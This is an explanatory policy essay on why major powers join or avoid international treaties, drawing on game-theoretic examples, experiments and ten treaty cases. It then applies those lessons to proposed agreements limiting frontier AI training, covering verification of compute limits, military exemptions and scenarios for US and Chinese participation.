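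*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) uses a more detailed model of trade that includes global supply chains. In that model, a climate club achieved 33 to 68 per cent of what the best worldwide carbon price would, while taxes on the carbon in imports achieved only 3.4 per cent. The European Union's new carbon charge on imports is closer to those taxes. It covers only a few goods, so a country that stays outside European climate policy loses little on the rest of its exports.

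### When one outsider can undo everyone's effort

In the ten-state example, each state that stays out reduces the benefit a little, but other goals fail completely if one state holds back. For example, smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

Now suppose that each state still pays 3.5 to act but gains 10 only if all ten act. If nine have acted, the tenth nets 6.5 by joining them and nothing by staying out. It joins even if there is no penalty for staying out, because it cannot benefit without acting.

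But a state that acts while another holds back loses 3.5, so each has to trust all the others. If each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to act, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. A state that acts then gains 6.3 on average, more than the 3.5 it gives up. If each is only 85 per cent likely to act, the chance falls to 23 per cent and acting is no longer worthwhile. Acting is worthwhile only when each is more than about 89 per cent likely to act. Verification therefore matters a great deal, because even modest doubts about each state add up to serious doubt that all of them will act.

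A single state with different interests can also block the whole agreement. If acting costs one state 12, it would lose 2 by joining, so it refuses. The other nine would gain 58.5 in total, so they could easily cover that loss, but the state could hold out for much more. Russia was in a similar position when the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without it.

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban made its entry into force depend on all 44 named states ratifying it. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing even though the treaty is not in force, so restraint by some states evidently had value without restraint by all. Requiring everyone to join makes sense if one outsider would destroy the benefit, but otherwise it gives reluctant states a veto for little in return.

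The threat of a climate catastrophe could force states to cooperate if they knew exactly how much pollution would trigger one, because each state would know that its own failure to limit pollution could bring the catastrophe about. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in these circumstances "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of a game. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 apiece and ten more at €1 apiece to contribute to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a large sum. Before they played, the students proposed a group target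 and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. A student could contribute 15 chips for €6. If the other nine did so, a student who contributed nothing would save €6 but lose €15. In other versions, the students knew only a possible range for the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both, and a spinning wheel determined the exact values after they had contributed.

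| Chips needed | Loss for each student | Average group target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167.0 | 79.9 | None |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, but cooperation collapsed when the students did not know how many chips they needed to avoid disaster. Within the range from 100 to 200, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth about €0.15 to the student who bought it. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip returned €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so each student again gained by leaving others to buy the chips.

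When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed far less than promised. When the students did not know the threshold, at least three quarters contributed less than they had pledged.

A later paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that a little uncertainty about the threshold need not ruin cooperation. Groups behaved very differently depending on whether the uncertainty was above or below a level that the theory had predicted. But the participants were students who played once, as equals, for small sums. A government would find it harder to give up something valuable now to avoid a loss decades later, so real negotiators might fail even if they knew the threshold.

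Barrett and Dannenberg add that a treaty can give states a similar reason to act together. They cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and the technical standards in MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships. A standard for oil tankers becomes more useful to each country as other countries adopt it.

### Senate votes and Senate time

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the US Senate can keep the country out of a treaty that the president wants. The requirement for a two-thirds Senate vote clearly mattered for the law of the sea convention and the comprehensive nuclear test ban.

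But the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons ban under the same two-thirds rule. American companies stood to gain from joining both. The rule determines how much opposition can block a treaty, but it does not explain why some treaties attract that much opposition and others almost none.

Domestic vetoes can explain why the United States so often signs treaties and then fails to ratify them, but they do not explain well why major powers avoid particular treaties. China and Russia have stayed out of the International Criminal Court and the landmine ban, as the United States has, even though neither has a legislature that would defy its leaders over a treaty. And Bill Clinton himself decided not to sign the landmine ban.

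Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse argued in 2015 that scarce time on the Senate floor also delays treaties. Senators who spend a week on a treaty cannot spend it on a budget, a judge or a bill that voters care about. A treaty with majority support may wait for years because nobody thinks it is worth the time. Their argument implies that a president with many allies in the Senate might even push treaties less, because he has a better chance of passing domestic laws.

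This explanation fits treaties that have waited decades without a vote, such as the labour convention sent to the Senate in the 1940s. It may help explain why the law of the sea convention never reached the Senate floor. It does not explain Kyoto or the test ban, which senators found time to vote against, or the disability convention's failure in 2012, since the Senate had already spent the time on it.

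### American exceptionalism

Some scholars attribute the American record on treaties to a belief that the country has a special role in the world and a superior constitution, and so should not have to follow rules made for others. The disability convention is good evidence for this view, because joining it would have placed almost no burden on the United States. Many of the senators who opposed it said they were defending national sovereignty.

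Anu Bradford and Eric Posner argued in 2011 that China and the European Union, like the United States, try to shape international law around their own values and interests, and claim exceptions when it does not suit them. China, for example, rejected the South China Sea award, France obtained a seven-year opt-out from war crimes jurisdiction, and the European Community secured a clause that let its members meet their ozone limits jointly.

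Bradford and Posner argue persuasively that major powers seek special terms, but these powers still differ in how often they join treaties. The EU or its leading members belong to nearly all the treaties that the United States has avoided, including the law of the sea convention, the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. China's membership record also looks better than the American one, partly because several treaties required less of it. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission target for China, and the ozone treaty gave it ten extra years to comply, as well as funding.

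### What a powerful state can get without joining

A state has less reason to join a treaty if it can get the same benefits without joining. The United States relies on its navy to keep sea lanes open and has used sanctions and bilateral agreements to protect its soldiers from the International Criminal Court. India secured civil nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China depended on exports and had no comparable alternative to the WTO, and it accepted harsh terms when it joined.

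Good alternatives explain why a state can stay out of a treaty, but not why some of these states joined on special terms. Whether a state gets special terms seems to depend on how much the other parties need it. A ban on spreading nuclear weapons would have meant little without the states that had them, so the others accepted a treaty that gave those states special status. European governments needed Russia to bring the Kyoto Protocol into force and gave it trade concessions. The governments that wanted a landmine ban could clear their own minefields without American help, and they refused to weaken the text for the United States.

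This explanation can become circular, because one can always say afterwards that a state that stayed out must have had a good alternative. It is more convincing where the state's alternatives could be judged beforehand, as with China's dependence on exports or the reach of the US Navy. It is less convincing for India and the test ban, because India objected to the treaty itself and it was not clear in 1996 that India could test without lasting punishment.

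### Strict treaties and large ones

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply well because their treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty requires more of its parties and gives them more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. States often avoid this problem by agreeing only to what they already planned to do.

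The ten-state example gives the same result. Suppose the four members invite a fifth and ask it to do half as much as they do. It gives up 1.75 and gets back 0.5 from its own effort, so joining leaves it 1.25 worse off, instead of the 2.5 it would lose with a full share. An exemption reduces the loss, but the loss disappears only when the new member has no real duty left.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a treaty can end up requiring more of its members if the most willing states begin alone and admit others gradually. If everyone negotiates together from the start, the least willing states can hold the terms down. In Nordhaus's figures, for example, with damage from carbon dioxide at $25 a tonne, the European Union would prefer a carbon price of $38, the United States $28, China $14 and South Africa $9. South Africa would still accept up to about $18 rather than have no agreement,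 so a treaty that needed every region's consent could not set a price above that.

A group can avoid this problem without being tiny. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends that about twenty of the largest emitters negotiate on climate, without the many countries that emit very little. But this would not have solved the disagreement at Kyoto, because the United States, China and India would all have been in the group.

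Stricter treaties tend to attract fewer members, but negotiators can reduce this trade-off. The landmine ban was strict, and the largest military powers stayed out, while the Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting governments choose their own targets. The Montreal Protocol became stricter and gained members at the same time, with the help of payments, trade restrictions and cheap substitutes for the chemicals it controlled.

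### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the statistical studies of what treaties do. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

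Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN convention on children's rights had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

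Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature linked to better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Unexpectedly, the effects were largest when researchers counted from the date of signature. They were much smaller when counted from ratification and absent when counted from entry into force, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. He and Poirier think negotiation itself may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already started to change, in which case less of the change is due to the treaty.

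The review is the broadest of its kind. Before finishing it, the researchers published a plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that listed comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of parties, so they did not simply search the results for a striking pattern. There are still several reasons to treat the headline finding with caution.

To compare results on child labour with results on trade flows, the researchers divided each estimated effect by its uncertainty and averaged the resulting statistics. A very large study of a tiny effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a large one. The average shows how consistently the studies detected an effect, but is a poor guide to how large or valuable the effect was.

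States also choose which treaties to join, so parties and non-parties differ before the treaty takes effect. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Appel, in *Causal Inference, International Law, and Maritime Disputes*, raised concerns about causal inference in a different study, on whether the law of the sea convention helps states settle disputes peacefully. The same concerns apply to much of the research that Hoffman and colleagues combined.

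Some important treaties are also very hard to study in this way. Every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so there are no outsiders to compare with members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented wars or weapons programmes, but nobody can count how many. Studies could find no measurable effect even if a few treaties do a great deal of good and many do nothing.

In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little sign that belonging to the GATT or the WTO increased a country's trade. Economists have argued about it since, and many later studies did find an increase. The review is probably right to rank trade treaties above the rest, but they are also easier to evaluate because governments publish detailed trade figures every year.

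### The cases compared

The table summarises ten treaties. "Cost" means the cost to the major powers at the time they decided whether to join.

| Treaty | Excludable benefit | Cost to the major power | Verification | Participation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of the sea | Small: seats in its institutions and firmer seabed claims | Seabed rules and compulsory arbitration | Ships and claims are easy to observe | United States outside, China in with exclusions | United States follows most rules, China rejects the 2016 award |
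| GATT and WTO | Large: secure access to markets | High for China in 2001, lower for the founders | Tariffs are public, subsidies less so | All in, on unequal terms | Trade rules still operate, but losers can block rulings |
| Criminal Court | Very small | Possible trials of soldiers and leaders | Prosecutor investigates but has no police | United States, Russia and China outside | Warrants restrict travel, but several parties have not made arrests |
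| Kyoto Protocol | Small: trade in emission credits | High for the United States, almost none for Russia and China | National reports, which experts review | United States signed only, Russia joined after concessions | Small or uncertain effect on emissions |
| Paris Agreement | Small | Low, since each party sets its own target | National reports | Nearly all in, United States left twice | Wide membership, weak targets |
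| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civil nuclear trade | Low for the five nuclear-weapon states | Inspectors check the other parties | Five in with privileges, India outside | Nine states have the bomb |
| Test ban | Almost none | Loss of the option to test | Strong, except for very small explosions | United States and China signed only, Russia revoked its ratification | Not in force, but most testing has stopped |
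| Chemical weapons | Trade in certain chemicals | Low for the United States, which was already destroying its stocks | Inspectors visit plants | All in, United States with legal limits | Parties destroyed all the stocks they declared |
| Landmine ban | None | High for states that expect a land war | Parties report on themselves | United States, Russia, China and India outside | Parties destroyed over 55 million mines, five have left |
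| Ozone layer | Trade in the chemicals, and money for poorer parties | Low once substitutes existed | Self-reporting and air measurements | All in, on different timetables | CFC production nearly ended |

Major powers joined treaties most readily when countries that stayed out risked losing trade. But the chemical weapons and ozone treaties also required little of them, so these cases don't show how much the trade penalties mattered. China's entry into the WTO is the only clear case of a major power accepting heavy burdens in return for a large benefit reserved for members. Good verification did not guarantee membership. The test ban treaty is not in force, despite its excellent monitoring network. Every state joined the ozone treaty even though it has no inspectors.

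Ten treaties are too few to measure how much each factor matters, especially since the entries are judgements by someone who already knows the results. The selection is also lopsided, because it leaves out talks that collapsed before producing a text and the many routine treaties, such as those on post and civil aviation, that major powers joined without much argument. A larger sample might make major powers look considerably more cooperative.

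The cases are also not independent of one another. Russia linked Kyoto to its WTO application. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed other powerful states' chances of ratifying several different treaties, including Brazil's chance of joining the landmine ban. The comparison also cannot show what would have happened under different treaty terms. For example, a trade penalty in the landmine treaty might have led the United States to join, or led some of the treaty's supporters not to sign.

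## Whether agreements on frontier AI would follow the same patterns

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit or supervise frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China has backed any of them. The drafts differ most in how they treat states that stay out. Some would only restrict trade with outsiders, while the strictest would let members attack an outsider's data centres as a last resort.

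### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published a detailed draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas Trump uses the word for AI in general. MIRI fears that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and wants to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

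The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body running the agreement day to day. Amendments would bind every party once the Council agreed to them, so two governments could rewrite the duties of all the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its five nuclear-weapon states less power, since they can only block amendments.

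The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections and to findings that a party has broken the agreement. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which no single party can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by requiring constant monitoring of declared data centres and by letting both powers use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other.

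The main limits apply to training, the process that creates a model, and count the arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

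Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the upper limit. Companies could keep running models like V3 but could not train new ones on that scale.

A limit on training operations weakens as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), barely above the level at which monitoring starts. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think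 the limits would fail without the ban.

Within 120 days, every party would have to place every group of chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s in declared sites. Private companies could still own the chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent. Members would normally refuse to sell either to outsiders, who could still rent monitored chips over the internet. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or carry out military strikes on them, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

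Using force against a state outside the agreement has a weak legal basis. A treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights without its consent, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may require striking first, but most international lawyers reject a right to attack before a threat is imminent. A strike on a nuclear-armed outsider could also start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

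A party could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and members could still use force against it afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because leaving would not free a state from the ban in practice, some governments would be reluctant to join.

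### Milder treatment of outsiders

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would pause development only under certain conditions. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. The terms contain no penalty for countries that stay out, though Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to join. They say the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

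This treaty would restrict much less than MIRI's, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that passes a biology exam may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, so a government that wanted to continue could dispute almost any alarming result. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. A fixed computing limit would avoid disputes over test results but would ban many harmless models.

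*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that relies more on trade. A new international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if they enforced its standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* says the plan follows the model of existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that states already refuse flights from countries without ICAO certification.

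A ban on imports made with uncertified AI models would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can easily tell where a plane took off, but not whether a factory used such a model to design a car part. The ozone treaty's parties gave up a ban on goods made with CFCs for a similar reason. An import ban of this kind could also break WTO rules unless an exception applied. A ban on the AI products themselves would be easier to enforce, and the EU already keeps systems that break its AI Act out of its market. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of trade and transport treaties, concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

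Finke asks how a computing limit like MIRI's should end, assuming that China and the NATO members have signed it but some weaker AI developers have not. An outsider might obtain enough chips to match the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice period is four months to leave members free to respond within that time. Larger sites take longer, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

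MIRI's twelve-month withdrawal period would protect the remaining members by giving them time to dismantle a departing state's chips, while Finke's four-month period is meant to keep the departing state from falling behind. The United States and China might each want a short period for itself and a long one for the other.

Finke also recommends that the limit last five years, while a new organisation works out when governments could safely relax it. If the parties then disagreed about the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

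| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who joins | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | At least the United States and China | Enough countries to make trade rules effective | China and NATO members |
| Main rule | A ban above 10²⁴ operations | A pause if tests show unacceptable risk | National enforcement of common standards | A computing limit for five years |
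| Outsiders | No chips, then sanctions and possibly force | No fixed penalty | Less trade | Members may leave if one catches up |
| Military AI | Included | Included if possible | Excluded | No separate rule |

### How few states would have to join

Few states could build a frontier model, which should help. Hoffman and colleagues found some evidence that treaties negotiated by fewer countries worked better. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that small groups of leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first, since broad membership takes longer.

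An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another country might catch up within a couple of years. The agreement would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which make essential chips or equipment. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

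Who has to join also depends on the danger. If one superintelligent system could kill everyone, a single outsider could make everyone else's restraint useless, just as one country that still had smallpox could have undone its eradication elsewhere. But if the main dangers are cyberattacks, accidents and help for terrorists, each developer that takes more care reduces the risk somewhat, so a partial agreement is worth having. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about who has to join.

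### Whether members could withhold chips and models

Chips are one of the few AI resources that members could deny to outsiders. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The ozone treaty's trade ban relied on a similar concentration of producers.

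However, China has its own chip industry, and American export controls have given it a strong reason to expand that industry. According to VOA, the United States still allows some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips.

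The United States could use these controls in negotiations by offering to relax them. China would gain a good deal from an agreement that gave it normal access to the best chips, much as it gained secure export markets by joining the WTO. But the United States would have to give up an advantage it now has without any agreement. The offer will also be worth less to China once Chinese factories can make comparable chips.

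Models are much harder to withhold. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these had open weights. No treaty could recall the copies, so for published models MIRI's draft would only limit further training. Members could still deny outsiders newer models, but this would matter less if a Chinese or American company outside the agreement kept publishing its own.

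### Whether inspectors could detect a breach

Very large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. We can estimate how large a secret project would have to be by assuming that it runs for half a year and that each chip works at the rate implied by Scher and colleagues' estimate for sixteen H100s. Each chip would then complete about 1.56 × 10²² operations. The last column uses their estimates of how easily governments could find sites of different sizes.

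| Operations in the secret training run | H100s needed for half a year | Ease of finding them at one site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 64 | Quite difficult |
| 10²⁵ | 640 | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ | 6,400 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10²⁷ | 64,000 | Easy |

A state could therefore exceed the draft's upper limit tenfold with about 640 chips, which would have cost roughly $20 million in 2025. It could also divide them among several buildings. Inspectors would be more likely to find the chips if they had tracked them since manufacture, but many were sold before anyone began tracking them.

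*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check compliance. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that they can still run models for users but cannot easily train a large model together. Another is to rerun part of a declared task in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods need years of research, though physical access could often replace the missing technology.

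Whistleblowers might reveal a secret project that inspectors had missed. MIRI's draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum, but scientists in a closed military programme would still take a great risk by speaking out. Good monitoring did not bring the United States or China into the nuclear test ban, but fear of secret cheating may be a larger obstacle for AI, because a hidden training run could produce a model that its owner could then copy thousands of times.

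### What the leader would give up

Finke cites an estimate that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would stop trying to extend that lead, admit Chinese inspectors and lose much of the income companies expect from better models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, including the risk that inspections would reveal secrets, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify accepting them.

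A freeze might also preserve part of the American lead, because companies could keep using their existing models and the United States has many of the best. China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage, just as the nuclear test ban would leave it with less test data than the United States. The US Senate rejected the test ban despite that advantage. American officials may care more about future progress than about protecting their existing lead.

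The United States also has an alternative to an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that it might not need one in the short term if export controls held back its rivals and it could prevent the theft of its models. It could then regulate its own companies without fear that others would overtake them. Powerful states have often stayed out of treaties when they had such alternatives. This alternative would weaken if China closed the gap or published models nearly as good as the American ones.

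A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the conditional treaty compared AI to climate negotiations, in which large polluters resisted costs they thought disproportionate. The comparison works if governments expect large profits and distant harm. It would fit less well if each government involved came to believe that losing control of an AI system was likely and would kill its own citizens, because none could then avoid the harm by leaving the costs to others.

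### Whether armies would be exempt

Governments usually exclude military AI from general AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security, partly because the laws it surveyed often exempt them. Governments also keep many military AI rules secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has any.

An exemption for defence would probably make it easier for the major powers to join. The Council of Europe convention excludes defence, and the Biden administration signed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries. American forces have the same reason to want it, and neither side would readily let the other inspect its command systems.

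But a military exemption could defeat the purpose of a training limit. A company that wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, could arrange a defence contract, train the model in an exempt data centre and later release a civilian version. If the danger comes from losing control of a powerful model, a model trained under a defence contract would be just as dangerous as any other.

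A narrower exemption might work better. The agreement could limit all model training but let armies decide how to use the models it allowed. MIRI's draft already permits more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen takes the opposite approach. It concerns human involvement in military operations and does not limit training.

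### Whether ratification could keep pace

Because treaties often take years to enter into force and AI changes within months, a computing limit could be out of date before it took effect. If ratification took two years and efficiency improved threefold each year, a model at the limit would by then be as capable as one that needed nine times as many operations at signing. Even willing governments can move slowly, as with the Council of Europe convention, which received one ratification in two years.

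Governments can act much faster if they want to. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as the GATT's members did for 47 years. An executive agreement would be quicker, but a later president could end it more easily. The Senate has also insisted on treaties for militarily significant arms limits.

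Once in force, an agreement could leave technical details to a smaller body. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Parties to the ozone treaty can already adjust its deadlines without new ratifications. Governments may resist this flexibility for AI, though, because a small change in a computing limit could stop a project worth billions of dollars.

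### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, objects that the United States could not verify that China was keeping a promise to slow down. This is a strong argument against relying on a promise alone. At present neither country inspects the other's data centres, and most of the technical methods for checking how chips are used do not exist. China would have the same doubts about American promises.

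Supporters of an agreement reply that it would not require either side to trust the other. The Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites in the late 1980s, although they had been enemies for decades. A first agreement could cover only what inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips in declared data centres. It would prevent less than a broader agreement, but each side would learn whether the other allowed inspections. This argument is convincing for large sites but much less so for a few hundred hidden chips.

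Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that governments would reach a strict agreement in time. Before a disaster, most will not accept the sacrifices it requires. After one, the necessary chips and methods may have spread too widely to control. Governments may also respond to a frightening event by competing harder to develop AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious warning, but the United States and China responded only with a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), limits what a company may build.

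Scher and colleagues accept that political support does not exist yet and propose building up to their agreement in stages, starting with hotlines and shared information. They also want a full text ready in case leaders suddenly change their minds. The 1963 test ban, signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, suggests that a shock can speed up negotiations. But diplomats had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, and countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. So it makes sense to prepare texts and inspection methods now, even if Leicht is right about the present.

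Others doubt that China could have an independent regulator. The conditional treaty would rely on safety institutes that could tell their own government to stop a project. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though five institutions together did similar work, according to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite. All of China's regulators ultimately answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders also want China to succeed in AI, so an institute that found a model dangerous might not be allowed to say so.

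The same problem could arise in the United States, where a president determined to stay ahead might replace officials who recommended a pause. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a monitored training run, so neither country would depend on the other's regulator. However, an inspector could refuse approval simply to hold back a competitor. The conditional treaty could instead let foreign experts attend tests without giving them a veto.

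### If both powers join but exempt their armed forces

The United States and China might agree on tests for civilian models, security against theft and a duty to report serious incidents, while exempting their armed forces and intelligence services. This would be the easiest binding agreement for them to accept, because it would protect both from criminals and accidents without greatly reducing either's military power. The current dialogue already shares some of these aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

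An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would become more likely if an AI system caused serious damage in both countries and neither could blame the other, or if American companies wanted the rules to apply to their Chinese competitors. Trump's opposition to international regulation makes a binding treaty unlikely soon, but he might accept an arrangement between the two governments without an international organisation.

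The agreement would leave the training of military AI, secret research and the use of AI in war unregulated. Companies with both civilian and military customers could move their riskiest projects into exempt military work. Other countries might accept the two powers' exemptions at first, as non-nuclear states accepted those of the nuclear powers in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially if membership gave them access to chips and models. They would have less reason to accept them if the two powers used them to keep racing.

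### If one power stays out

China might refuse to join if it thought an agreement would freeze the American lead, or if the United States kept its export controls in place. The agreement would then not cover Chinese developers or their open-weight models, which people in member countries could still download. Under a strict limit, the United States could lose its lead in about seven months. It would probably use a withdrawal clause before then, as five European states did when they left the landmine treaty because an armed neighbour outside the treaty seemed more threatening.

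The United States could stay out because a president rejected the agreement or because 34 senators opposed it, which would leave most of the leading companies unregulated. China would have little reason to limit itself while those companies kept developing AI, though it might still accept rules that mainly restricted others' models or gave it influence over developing countries. American politics could change. Ansari, the Democratic congresswoman who attended the climate conference in Antalya, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA, but such a law would not bind China.

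Safety standards would hold up better than a strict limit on computing if one major power stayed out. A company loses little by protecting its models from theft or testing them for dangerous abilities, even if a foreign rival does neither. These measures could make accidents less likely in member countries, but they would not stop anyone outside the agreement from building something that harmed everyone.

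### If middle powers go ahead alone

The third possibility doesn't require the United States and China to agree. The EU, Canada, Australia and other governments behind the September 2026 call could turn its proposals into common rules for any company selling AI to their citizens. Further incidents would make this more likely, especially if the United States and China kept refusing binding rules. The EU already has an AI law and regulators to build on.

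Their main advantage is the size of their combined market. A company might apply the same safety procedures everywhere because separate versions would cost more. It could also withhold a model from those countries, as Meta did in the EU in 2024. The Netherlands could put pressure on chip makers by restricting ASML's exports, and South Korea could do so by restricting exports of memory chips. But both countries depend on the United States for defence, and the United States has shown by sanctioning the International Criminal Court that it is willing to punish institutions it opposes.

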